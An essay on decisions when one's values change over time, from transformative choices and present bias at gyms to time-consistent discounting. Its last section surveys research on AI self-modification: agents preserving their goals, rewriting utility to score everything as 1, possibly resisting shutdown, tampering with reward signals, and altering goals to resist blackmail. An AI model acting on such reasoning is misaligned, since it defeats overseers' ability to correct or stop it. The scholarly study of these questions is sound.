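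It might help to find something that Aneri will value equally before and after she joins the police. She may like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but each of her ratings is for a whole life, including the job, and as an officer she would value any life in the police more than she does now. The difference that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes to her rating of a life may stay the same. Matching this difference at the two times fixes the size of the units on her scale but not the zero point, so all her ratings as an officer might still be 3 units too high.

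That would not affect Fernando's choice, because he will have the same later values whatever he decides, and an extra 3 would raise the scores of both options equally. But the officer exists in only one of Aneri's possible lives, so any error in the zero point affects only that side of the comparison.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change in a rating with a difference between two earlier ratings. Suppose Aneri used to rate police work at 6 and warehouse work at 1. As an officer, she may judge that her rating of police work has risen by as much as the old gap between the two. That gap was 5, so her rating of police work is now 11. Two comparisons of this kind would fix both the units and the zero point.

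People can plausibly make such comparisons sometimes, but they have to remember how strongly they used to feel, and Aneri needs the answer before she joins. She could ask serving officers how much their attitudes have changed, but she is unlikely to get an exact figure, and small errors matter. If her later rating would be 13, police work comes out ahead whenever the weight on her later values is above about 0.57. If it would be 10, police work can at best tie, and only if she gives her present values no weight.

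### Not knowing what it will be like

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Someone who has never eaten durian can't know what it tastes like. That matters little, but becoming a parent may be just as impossible to imagine in advance, and it may also change what a person values. If how much she values a life depends partly on what it is like to live it, she can't know beforehand how to rate it.

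Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else they care about. People could avoid the problem just as well by considering only how morally good each option is.

His own answer is to treat a future rating as one more thing to be uncertain about. His example is whether to adopt a child, which he had been trying to decide for over a decade. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 per cent rate it at 3, and 30 per cent rate it at −12. Someone who knew nothing else about how he would react would have an expected rating of −0.8.

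Aneri might think there is a 60 per cent chance that she would come to rate police work at 15, and a 40 per cent chance that she would rate it at 5. The average is 11, so the threshold is still 0.8. She can use the average only if she gives the same weight to both possible future selves. If she gives more weight to values like her own, the self who never takes to the job will count for more, and police work will score lower than it would if she used the average.

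Paul replies that if we choose in this way we "give up on authentically owning the decision", because we let data about other people replace our own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the data are evidence about what the chooser herself will value, so she isn't like someone who settles a moral question by finding out what most people think. Pettigrew seems right about forecasting, but Aneri can't learn from the data whether to welcome the change. She may feel that the decision is her own only if she has considered that too.

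Sarah Moss objects that statistics about parents in general don't give a person the knowledge he needs to act, because he can't rule out that people like him react differently. Pettigrew replies that a doctor faces the same difficulty with a treatment that cured 98 per cent of trial patients, so the difficulty isn't unique to experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand. In both cases one can allow for the uncertainty. A moderately anxious person who thinks that anxious people may find parenthood harder can lower his estimate, even if he doesn't know by how much.

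### Becoming easy to please

Pettigrew also raises what he calls the Stoic objection to equal weights, named after the Stoic advice to change one's desires when one can't change the world. Suppose a woman living under an oppressive government can either work for reform or teach herself to approve of things as they are. She has one past, one present and one future self. All three would rate the reformed society at 10. Her past and present selves rate the unreformed one at 6, but if she changed her values, her future self would rate it at 20. With equal weights, reform averages 10 and approval averages about 10.7, which implies that she should teach herself to approve of the oppression.

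Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that we could give no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to value oppression. That would not cover milder cases of what we call selling out, in which someone drops a worthwhile commitment because another would be easier to satisfy. For these cases, he again relies on closeness. If the woman's future self has a weight of 0.2 because her values are so different, and the other two have 0.4 each, approval scores only 8.8.

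As with Fernando, the weight has to keep falling as the later self becomes more enthusiastic. If it stayed at 0.2, a future rating of 27 would be enough to make approval the better choice. Bricker's complacency pill, which would make a person content with anything, could presumably produce such a rating.

Other people can also cause someone to approve of a choice later. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that he says he is glad when he learns what the government did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein have proposed that influencing people's choices is acceptable if those people would approve of the influence. The government's influence meets this condition but still seems incompatible with the man's autonomy. Pettigrew credits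 Paul and Sunstein with pointing out the problem.

A person may therefore have a good reason to discount preferences that her own choice would create, but weighting them by how close they are to her current values doesn't seem to be the right way to express that reason. It would give less weight to the preferences of a more light-hearted future Giang, though Giang would like to become that person. It also treats values that someone learns through experience the same as values she absorbs from the people around her. If officers come to value conformity because they have seen people get hurt when colleagues ignored procedure, Aneri should take their opinion seriously even though it is far from her own. If they come to like whatever their colleagues like, their contentment is much weaker evidence about which job she should take.

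## The gym member who never goes

Aneri has to guess what years in the police would do to her values. Someone joining a gym has an easier forecast, since she wants to be fit now and expects to want it next month. Many people still get it wrong. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) used electronic records of every visit to study 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years.

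At two of the clubs, a monthly membership cost between $70 and $85, and a pass for ten visits cost $100. Members who paid the full monthly fee spent an average of $75 a month in their first six months and came 4.4 times a month. Each visit cost them about $17, when they could have paid $10 with a pass. Four-fifths of them would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, they paid the club an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than they would have paid with passes.

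The average member went about once a week. But a tenth of the full-fee members came no more than about once every four months, and many others kept paying after they had stopped going. Those who cancelled waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187, although they could cancel by letter or in person. One in five waited at least four months.

The clubs also sold an annual membership, which cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member renewed it. Once DellaVigna and Malmendier allowed for differences such as age and sex, monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after the first year, even though people who pay extra for the freedom to leave each month ought to leave more often.

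### What a new member fails to foresee

DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. Those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice as often as the club members actually went. The comparison is rough because the mall visitors and the club members were different people, but anyone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to buy a monthly membership. When asked to assume they would go only five times, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

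The new member is like the saver who buys a cabin because she assumes she will always love the mountains. She gives full weight to what she expects to want on a Wednesday evening next month. She expects to want to exercise, but when the evening comes she would rather stay at home. She has failed to foresee a kind of discounting, because that evening she will give her later health less weight, relative to the effort of going, than she gives it today.

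Economists often describe this as present bias, an extra weight on the present over every later time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a simple version, in which the value of a plan at time t is

V(t) = u(t) + β · [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

Here u(t) is how well off the person is at t, and δ is an ordinary exponential discount for each period of delay. The new element, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion. If β is 1, the person discounts exponentially and never changes her mind. If β is a half and δ is 1, she gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of a half.

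Suppose a visit to the gym takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of health later, and a woman gives anything in the future half the weight she gives the present. On Sunday, the whole of Wednesday's visit is in the future, so she values it at −3 + 5 = 2 and plans to go. On Wednesday, she counts the effort in full but still halves the health benefit, so she values the visit at −6 + 5 = −1 and stays at home.

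A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, so a naive woman buys a monthly gym membership on Sunday because she expects to use it. A sophisticated woman correctly predicts on Sunday whether she will go to the gym on Wednesday.

She might still buy the membership. Suppose 2 of the 6 units are the price of a visit, which she would otherwise pay at the door. If she has already paid a flat fee, Wednesday's visit is worth −4 + 5 = 1 to her on the day, and she goes. She would then be paying extra to make herself exercise. So the $17 visits alone don't show that gym members are naive.

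The delays in cancelling are better evidence. Suppose a member with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 no longer goes, and cancelling would take 15 units of effort but save her 1 unit for each day she has left. Cancelling today is a burden of 15, while cancelling tomorrow seems like only 11.2, which is 10.5 for the effort and 0.7 for the wasted day. If she is naive, she plans to cancel tomorrow, then puts it off again when tomorrow comes. A sophisticated member with the same β considers when she will really cancel. She would accept a delay of six days, which she counts as 14.7, but not seven, which she counts as 15.4.

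DellaVigna and Malmendier made a similar calculation, but let the effort of cancelling vary from day to day, so that even a naive member eventually reaches a day when cancelling is easy. With a β of 0.7, naive members would take more than 60 days to cancel, as the real members did, and about a fifth of the naive members would take more than 120. Sophisticated members would take less than 15 days even with a β of 0.5.

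This fits naive present bias well but doesn't prove it. DellaVigna and Malmendier say that people who overestimate how efficiently they will deal with chores would behave the same way, even without any conflict between their present and future selves. Pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain some of the findings, though not the mall visitors' optimistic forecasts. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, but not why members pay $17 for a $10 visit.

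### The four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin use an example about films to show how much foresight matters. A woman goes to the cinema every Saturday, but she must miss one of the next four films to write a report for work. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. The report will bring the same benefit later whenever she writes it, so she only has to consider which film to miss. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 1.

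If she had no present bias, she would compare the films' values of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and write the report on the first Saturday. Her present bias makes her count today's film at full value and any later film at half.

| Saturday | Cost of writing it today | Cost of waiting, as the naive woman sees it | What she does | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated woman sees it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
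| First | 3 | 2.5 (second Saturday) | Waits | 2.5 (second Saturday) | Waits |
| Second | 5 | 4 (third Saturday) | Waits | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Writes |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Waits | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Would wait |
| Fourth | 13 | None possible | Writes | None possible | Would write |

The naive woman always believes she will do the report the following week. She misses the film she most wanted to see.

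The sophisticated woman works backwards. If the report is still unwritten on the fourth Saturday, she will have to write it then. On the third she would rather wait, since missing a film worth 8 today seems worse than missing one worth 13 in a week. On the second she knows waiting means missing the Depp film, so she would rather write the report that day and miss the good film. On the first Saturday she can safely wait a week, because she knows she will write the report on the second.

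O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these results from a long-run standpoint, as if the woman were choosing before the first Saturday and counted every week equally. By that standard, the sophisticated woman loses 2 units by missing the second film instead of the first, and the naive woman loses 10. They admit that this standard favours one of her points of view over the others, and a present-aim theorist might ask why that one should take priority. But we can criticise the naive woman's result without this standard, because on each of the four Saturdays she would prefer having the report done on the second to having it done on the fourth.

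Even a slight bias can leave a naive person much worse off. Suppose β is 0.9 and a job becomes 10 per cent more unpleasant each week. Doing it next week always seems a little better than doing it now, because the discounted unpleasantness is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times today's. After a year of weekly postponements, the job is about 142 times as unpleasant as it was at the start. A sophisticated person with the same bias would put it off for one week at most.

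### When foresight hurts, and what commitment adds

Suppose the woman has a coupon for one of the same four films and can't afford to see any of the others. With no present bias, she would wait for the film worth 13. If she is naive, she skips the first two films, but on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 13 in a week, which she counts as 6.5.

The sophisticated woman does even worse. She knows that on the third Saturday she would give in and see the film worth 8. On the second Saturday, waiting for that film is worth only 4 to her, so she would see the film worth 5. On the first Saturday, waiting for the film worth 5 is worth only 2.5, so she uses her coupon immediately on a mediocre film worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to how cooperation unravels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

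A commitment device would help her. If a friend kept the coupon until the fourth Saturday, she could see the Depp film, which on the first Saturday she values at 6.5 units. She would give up any amount below 3.5 units for this arrangement. The naive woman would give up nothing, because she is sure she will wait anyway.

On the first Saturday, both women's favourite plan is to write the report on the second. The sophisticated woman will do that anyway, so a commitment device would add nothing for her. The naive woman badly needs a deadline to make her keep to the plan, but she sees no reason to ask for one. So the people who buy commitment devices are not always the ones who would gain most from them.

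The nobleman is sophisticated, and his legal document protects his ideals as the friend protects the coupon. But the woman's choices on the third Saturday come from a brief weakness for whatever is in front of her, while the nobleman's older self may oppose him for decades, after thinking about the matter as much as he has.

### Planning as a game between selves

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the woman on each Saturday as a separate player who controls only that day's choice. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) generalise this approach to an agent that may live forever and whose discount function may change as it ages.

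Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The agent may give its remaining rewards more or less weight as time passes. If it changes all the weights in the same proportion, it never wants to revise its plan, and in this respect it is like an exponential discounter.

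To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the agent counts a reward at step 5 twice as much as one at step 6 when it is at step 1, but three times as much when it is at step 4. It can have 1 unit at step 5 or 2.5 units at step 6. At step 1 it prefers the later reward, since 2.5 is more than 2. By step 4 it prefers the earlier one, since 2.5 is less than 3. Whenever the ratio between two weights changes, some pair of rewards produces a reversal like this.

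If the agent is also stationary, the condition allows only exponential discounting, which is Strotz's result. Without stationarity, it allows many more kinds of discounting. For example, an agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed date, and not at all about anything later, is time-consistent. An agent that always cares about only the present step and the next one is not time-consistent, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly it can do. The agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it sees a slightly bigger reward one step ahead, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

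An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. In another of their examples, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to three successive steps, but at the second step it will give weights of 3 and 1 to the two that remain. It can take 4 units now, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 unit now and let its next self choose between 3 units at the second step and 1 unit at the second followed by 3 at the third. Including the unit taken now, it values the first of these sequences at 5 and the second at 9, so it would most like to follow the second. But its next self will prefer the immediate 3 units, by 9 to 6. Taking 1 unit now would therefore lead to the sequence it values at 5, so the agent should take the 4 units instead.

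This kind of backward reasoning starts from a last step, and an agent that may live forever has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent still has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy that no self could gain by deviating from while the others follow it, whatever has happened so far.

1. Cut the game off after some number of steps, with no rewards after that. The selves are now players in a finite game, and working backwards from the last one gives an equilibrium.
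2. Do this for longer and longer games, which gives an endless list of policies.
3. The agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, so infinitely many policies on the list must agree about the first step. Infinitely many of those must also agree about the second, and so on. Following the agreements gives a single policy for the endless game.
4. Suppose some self could gain by departing from that policy. Lattimore and Hutter assume that rewards far enough ahead make almost no difference, so the self could also have gained in one of the long finite games. But the policies for those games were equilibria, so this is impossible.

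There may be several such policies. The agent that cares only about the present step and the next has two. Under one, its selves are ready to collect the reward at every odd step, which gives it 1/2 immediately. Under the other, they are ready at every even step, which gives it 2/3 at the second step. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should pick the even-step policy, since that self moves first, but they regard the general problem as a reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

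They describe an equilibrium policy as arguably rational, and the qualifier seems right. The woman who spends her coupon on the mediocre film is following such a policy. If she doesn't count pleasures that are over, then on each of the four Saturdays she would rather be on course to see the Depp film. Each of her selves makes the best choice available to it, yet all of them end up with a worse outcome than they could have had.

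### Work and play

A person can become inconsistent even if each of her aims is consistent on its own. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who must choose between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her and a day of work 0.3. She discounts play by half for each day of delay, but work by only a tenth, because its benefits come later. She adds up the values of each plan.

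| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But she will face the same table tomorrow, so she plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Alice's discounting went wrong for much the same reason when her concern depended on both memories that faded quickly and traits that faded slowly.

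Pitis proves that no way of combining the two aims will help if it meets three plausible conditions. The combined preferences must obey the standard axioms of expected utility and be time-consistent, and if two plans are equally good for each aim, they must be equally good overall. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the overall value of a plan is a weighted sum of its values for each aim.

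If two plans for tomorrow onwards are equally good for play but not for work, the combined preferences must discount the difference between the plans by a tenth between today and tomorrow, as the work aim does. If the plans differ only for play, the discount must be a half. No single rate can meet both requirements, so we must drop at least one of the conditions unless the two aims share a discount rate.

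The agent can stick to her plan if her preferences depend on what has already happened. On the first day, she values play on the second day at 0.25 and work on that day at 0.27, so she wants to work then. If she still uses those figures on the second day, she will work, but if she starts afresh, she will value play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, and play instead. Pitis shows that an agent can keep the old figures by tracking one extra parameter for each aim.

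This makes her consistent by letting her first-day self control all the later ones. Under the first day's weights, play loses almost half its value relative to work each day, so she will never play again. After three months she may wonder why she should follow weights that suited her on a single day in spring. Pitis discusses this conflict as one between generations and proposes a rule that gives up some consistency to treat later generations more fairly. Anyone who thinks the preferences of the nobleman's older self should be considered has a similar reason to accept some inconsistency in a single life.

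### Working out what someone wants

To infer what a person wants from what she does, we have to assume something about how she chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe another woman at a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 to her, exercising afterwards is worth −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. She gives the present step full weight, the next step half, and the one after that a third.

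Before she joins, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to her. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is worth 0. If she is naive, she pays for the membership and goes home. If she is sophisticated, she doesn't join. If she can commit herself in advance, she joins and exercises.

An observer who assumes that the naive woman is time-consistent will struggle to explain why she paid for a gym membership she doesn't use. He might decide that she values the membership itself. The sophisticated woman may mislead him more, because she acts just like someone with no interest in fitness, so he will see nothing odd.

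*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extends a standard method for inferring what a person wants from what she does. In the standard method, an observer starts with a range of guesses about what the person wants, works out what she would do in each case if she chose well, and favours the guesses that best predict what she did. The paper lets the observer also consider that she may have false beliefs or discount inconsistently, and that she may be naive or sophisticated about her inconsistency.

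Suppose an observer sees the woman, who has four weeks to write her report, write it on the fourth Saturday and miss the Depp film. He thinks the four Saturdays' films are equally likely to be worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, or 13, 8, 5 and 3. If he assumes that she is time-consistent, he will wrongly conclude that she likes the Depp film least, when in fact she likes it best, because a time-consistent person who liked it best would have written the report on the first Saturday.

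Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be time-consistent or naive with a β of one half. If she likes the Depp film least, she will write the report on the fourth Saturday either way. If she likes it best, she will write the report that day only if she is naive. So when he sees her write it then, he should think there is a one in three chance that she likes the film best. He could be certain that she does if he had also heard her say on the first Saturday that she would write the report the following week, and knew she meant it. Only a naive woman who likes the Depp film best would say that and then put the report off until the fourth Saturday.

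In one example from Evans and colleagues, a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route and reaches the café. To an observer who considers only time-consistent agents, the first seems to want doughnuts but to have ignored the nearer shop, and the second seems to have made a pointless detour. Both routes make sense if the agents want to eat at the café but would give in to a doughnut if they came close to one.

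Mistakes like these have practical consequences. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that an economist who saw only which contracts people bought, and assumed their expectations were accurate, would conclude that monthly members exercise at least twice a week. The economist would then overestimate how much gyms improve people's health. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) shows that when two systems compete to control an agent's choices, an observer who assumes the agent is rational can recommend changes that make it worse off.

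Better models help only up to a point. Skalse and Abate prove that if someone doesn't discount exponentially, even unlimited observation of her behavior will not generally reveal enough to determine what would be best by her own values. An observer also has to decide what counts as a preference, because the gym member would behave the same way whether she wants to be fit and β is a flaw in how she pursues it, or she really does prefer the sofa on Wednesday evenings.

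### Why later selves have to cooperate

On the first Saturday, the woman with the coupon wants to see the best film, but she can't, because on the third Saturday she would spend the coupon on something else. This is a problem for her even if she doesn't care at all what her later selves want, because she needs them to keep the coupon. People who are indifferent to their later selves' preferences often still depend on what those selves do.

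The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes self-control as a kind of bargaining between successive selves, most fully in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). These selves can't sign contracts with one another, but each can set a precedent. With the earlier figures, going to the gym tonight is worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the woman stays at home. Suppose she believes that she will go next Wednesday if she goes tonight, and won't if she doesn't. Next week's visit is worth 2 to her today, so going tonight is now worth −1 + 2 = 1. She cares no more about her health than before, but she no longer treats tonight's visit as a separate choice.

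She may doubt that tonight's choice will settle the later ones. If she could just as well start next week, going tonight has no value as a precedent. Ainslie recognises that people easily make exceptions, and uses this to explain why many of them find it easier to give up drinking than to drink moderately. Someone who has given up drinking can't easily pretend that one drink doesn't count. O'Donoghue and Rabin also question whether people can learn from their own past choices in this way. The woman can learn something about next week from going tonight only if she is unsure how strong her present bias is.

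The selves might not need such evidence if they all followed a simple rule: go if you have never missed a visit, and otherwise stay at home. As long as there is no known last visit, none of them would gain by breaking the rule alone. But never going is also an equilibrium, so the selves could settle on that instead. The rule also depends on the threat that one missed visit will end all later ones, which is hard to believe because every later self would do better if they all forgave the miss and started again. If the membership ends on a known date, the last self has no later self to influence and stays at home, so the one before has no reason to go either.

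Christine Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to picture a person's successive selves as bargaining partners. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she answers Parfit by arguing that the unity of a person is practical. A person has one body and has to decide what to do with it, and most of what she does, such as training for a marathon or being a good friend, takes time. Someone who has such an aim already sees herself as the person who will carry it out, so she doesn't need a separate reason to care about her future.

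This fits the gym member well, since she can't pay anyone else to exercise for her. The nobleman depends much less on his older self, because once he has signed the document, the law and his wife will carry out his plan whatever he thinks at fifty. Korsgaard could object that he treats the man of fifty as an obstacle, when that man will be living his life. He might well agree, but he can still give away the land. Her argument explains why someone with a project that takes many years must identify with the person who will finish it. It doesn't follow that she must give weight to new preferences unrelated to the project.

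Michael Bratman's account of planning separates these two cases more clearly. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people with limited time to think need plans to coordinate their actions over time, and that plans would be useless if people reconsidered them whenever their mood changed. He later suggested that someone tempted to abandon a plan may reasonably keep to it if she would later be glad she had, and would regret giving it up. The gym member meets this condition, because on Thursday morning she will be glad that she went. The nobleman doesn't expect to meet it, because at fifty he will wish he had kept the land, and he expects to go on wishing it.

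Someone who cares only about her present aims could ask why she should care on Wednesday how she will feel on Thursday. Bratman answers that being a planner includes a concern for how one will later see one's choices. That gives her a reason to be the sort of person who has this concern, since planners achieve more of what they want. But if she lacks the concern on a particular Wednesday, she may still see no reason to get up from the sofa.

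The saver can endow her land trust at thirty, and it won't depend on her help at seventy. If she wanted to spend her old age repairing mountain paths, she would have to rely on her older self, who would rather be in town. She could make her older self more willing by planning for a winter flat near her relatives, even if she now cared about the flat only as a way to get the paths repaired.

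## A machine that can rewrite its own goals

The saver can coax her older self into repairing mountain paths, but she can't choose what she will want at seventy. A computer program with access to its own code might be able to choose its later goals directly. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced artificial agents of almost any design would tend to keep their current goals and protect them from interference.

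His reason is that an agent's later actions will serve whatever goals it has by then. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then destroy the books it used to love, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change while it still loves them.

### A pill that Gandhi would refuse

A well-known thought experiment makes the same point about a person. On the online forum LessWrong, the contributor erratio imagines Gandhi as a perfect pacifist who is offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want his future self to kill people.

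He would refuse the pill even if he knew he would be glad afterwards to have taken it. He gives no weight to the preferences it would create, and few people would tell him he should. But our agreement with him may come from our view of murder. A murderer could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him a pacifist, and most of us would want him to take it. The thought experiment helps predict which changes an agent will resist, but not which changes it would be good for the agent to make.

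The pill is harder to refuse in small doses. Suppose each dose slightly weakens Gandhi's pacifism and comes with a payment large enough to make up for that by his values at the time. He minds each dose less than the one before, and may end up as someone he would have been horrified to become. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* compares this to a person who keeps playing a computer game for ten more minutes until the sun rises. Here the passing of time has the same effect as the pill, because the next ten minutes always seem more valuable than the sleep. The suggested remedy is to pick an obvious stopping point in advance, such as midnight, and treat any exception as giving up the whole plan.

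### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's informal argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step it acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. This function gives the whole history so far a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later scores by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They let the agent make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do.

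When considering a change, each of the three agents needs a function to score later steps and a prediction of how it will act in them. The agents differ in how they supply these.

- The hedonistic agent scores each later step with whatever function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent scores later steps with its present function, and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
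- The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts correctly that a new function would change how it acts.

In symbols, the value at step t of an action a is

Q(a) = E[ u(1) + γ · u(2) + γ² · u(3) + … ]

where u(1) is the score for the step the agent is about to take, u(2) the score for the one after, and so on. E means the average over the futures that the agent thinks possible. The hedonistic agent lets the function behind each score change along the way, while the other two use the same function throughout. The realistic agent's average also allows for the effects of self-modification on its later actions, and the ignorant agent's does not.

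Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they prove that one of the best possible policies is to adopt a function that scores everything as 1. No score can be higher than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), and this policy is worth exactly that whatever happens in the world. The theorem holds even if the agent foresees how badly it will act afterwards, because its new function will score acting badly as 1 too.

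The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. It assigns the same value to two plans that involve the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification. It won't seek out a harmful change, but it has no reason to avoid one, and it may damage its own circuits by accident.

If the realistic agent starts with the best policy by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. The proof goes step by step:

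1. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after something it might observe next.
2. By the agent's original function, the new policy does worse than the old one after that observation, and no better after any other.
3. The agent gives every observation some chance of happening, so it expects less from the new policy than from the old one.
4. It therefore rejects the new policy. Whatever policy it does adopt will choose well at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

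This lets the agent make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. It may even adopt a policy under which it would act badly in some situation, as long as its own choices never lead there.

The realistic agent treats its later preferences much as the nobleman treats his. It foresees them, as a sophisticated agent does, but takes them into account only because they will affect what happens.

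### An agent that could score every game as a win

Suppose an agent plays the same game repeatedly. Its function scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and it wins 0.6 of its games. It could adopt a function that scores every game as 1, but it would stop trying and win only 0.1 of them. If γ is 0.9, a steady score per game is worth ten times that score in total.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it | What it does |
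|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent defers completely to its future preferences, so it gains by making them easy to satisfy. Bricker's complacency pill was attractive for the same reason. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that had changed its preferences this way might not care whether anyone switched it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and people might find it hard to stop the agent.

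Partial deference may not be enough to prevent this. If the agent used a weighted average, as Pettigrew suggests for people, and gave the new function a weight of w, changing would score 0.1 + 0.9w per game, which is more than 0.6 when w is above 5/9. With a lower weight the agent would keep its function, but a different change that lost it fewer wins might still score higher than keeping it.

This doesn't mean the saver should ignore what she will want at seventy. The hedonistic agent goes wrong because it can choose its future preferences, which she can't do. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that agents make to themselves, so their theorems don't cover preferences that change on their own.

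An agent could instead count the later preferences it will have whatever it chooses and ignore those it would have to create. It would then keep its function in the game and still plan for the flat. The rule would be harder to apply if the agent's choice only changed how strong or likely a later preference was, as when moving to the mountains at thirty makes someone less likely to want to leave at seventy.

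### Hibbard's earlier proof

Everitt and colleagues improved on a result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Hibbard mainly worried that an artificial agent might deceive itself by interfering with its own observations. He proposed defining the agent's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of what it observes. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy even when he can't see them, and a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him. But an agent with such goals might still replace them with goals that are easier to satisfy through self-deception, so he needed to show that it wouldn't.

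His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together. Hibbard scores a policy π, given a history h, as

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action that π selects, π′ is the policy it selects for the next step, and ha′ is the history with that action added. The function u stays the same throughout, so the agent judges every possible successor by its present goals.

Suppose that the agent has the best policy and could switch to another that takes the same action now. Any benefit of switching would have to come after its next observation. But the best policy already picks the best combination of action and next policy after every possible history, so the other policy can't do better there. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not change its utility function or the way it discounts time.

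He assumes that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement, because he sees no point in doing so otherwise. His result depends heavily on this assumption. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result would hold even for their ignorant agent, which regards every self-modification as a tie. In their own theorem, the realistic agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes.

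Keeping a goal is of little use if the goal was wrong from the start. Omohundro describes a chess program whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins. It can keep this goal forever and raise the number without playing chess. Everitt and colleagues give a similar warning about their own theorem. It shows that a realistic agent won't change what it values, but not that the agent won't tamper with the signals it uses to measure how well it is doing.

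### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Omohundro allows for exceptions. A very odd utility function might reward the agent for having a different function. An agent might also delete parts of its function that it never expects to use, if they took up too much space. His more interesting exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that deters attackers by making itself value revenge and letting them see that it does. Kavka's leader, who has to want to retaliate to prevent an attack, is in the same position.

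Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend this to bargaining, promising and blackmail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackmailer will destroy 50 units of a machine's resources unless it hands over 20. The machine would rather give up the 20, so the blackmailer has good reason to threaten it. If the machine changes its goals so that it would rather lose the 50 than give in, and the blackmailer can see this, he may leave it alone. If he threatens it anyway, it will lose 50 instead of 20. The change serves the machine's original goals if it reduces the chance of a threat from certainty to less than 40 per cent.

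This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails when others can inspect an agent's goals and respond to them.

A machine may also accept a change to its goals to avoid something worse. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess-playing robot that would resist acquiring an interest in checkers, because it would then play less chess. If its owner would otherwise switch it off permanently, the robot should accept, since playing some chess is better than playing none. It would accept for the sake of chess, without considering the pleasure it would later take in checkers. MacIntosh's prisoner, who comes to care about keeping agreements because doing so will shorten his sentence, reasons the same way.

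### Not caring what happens later

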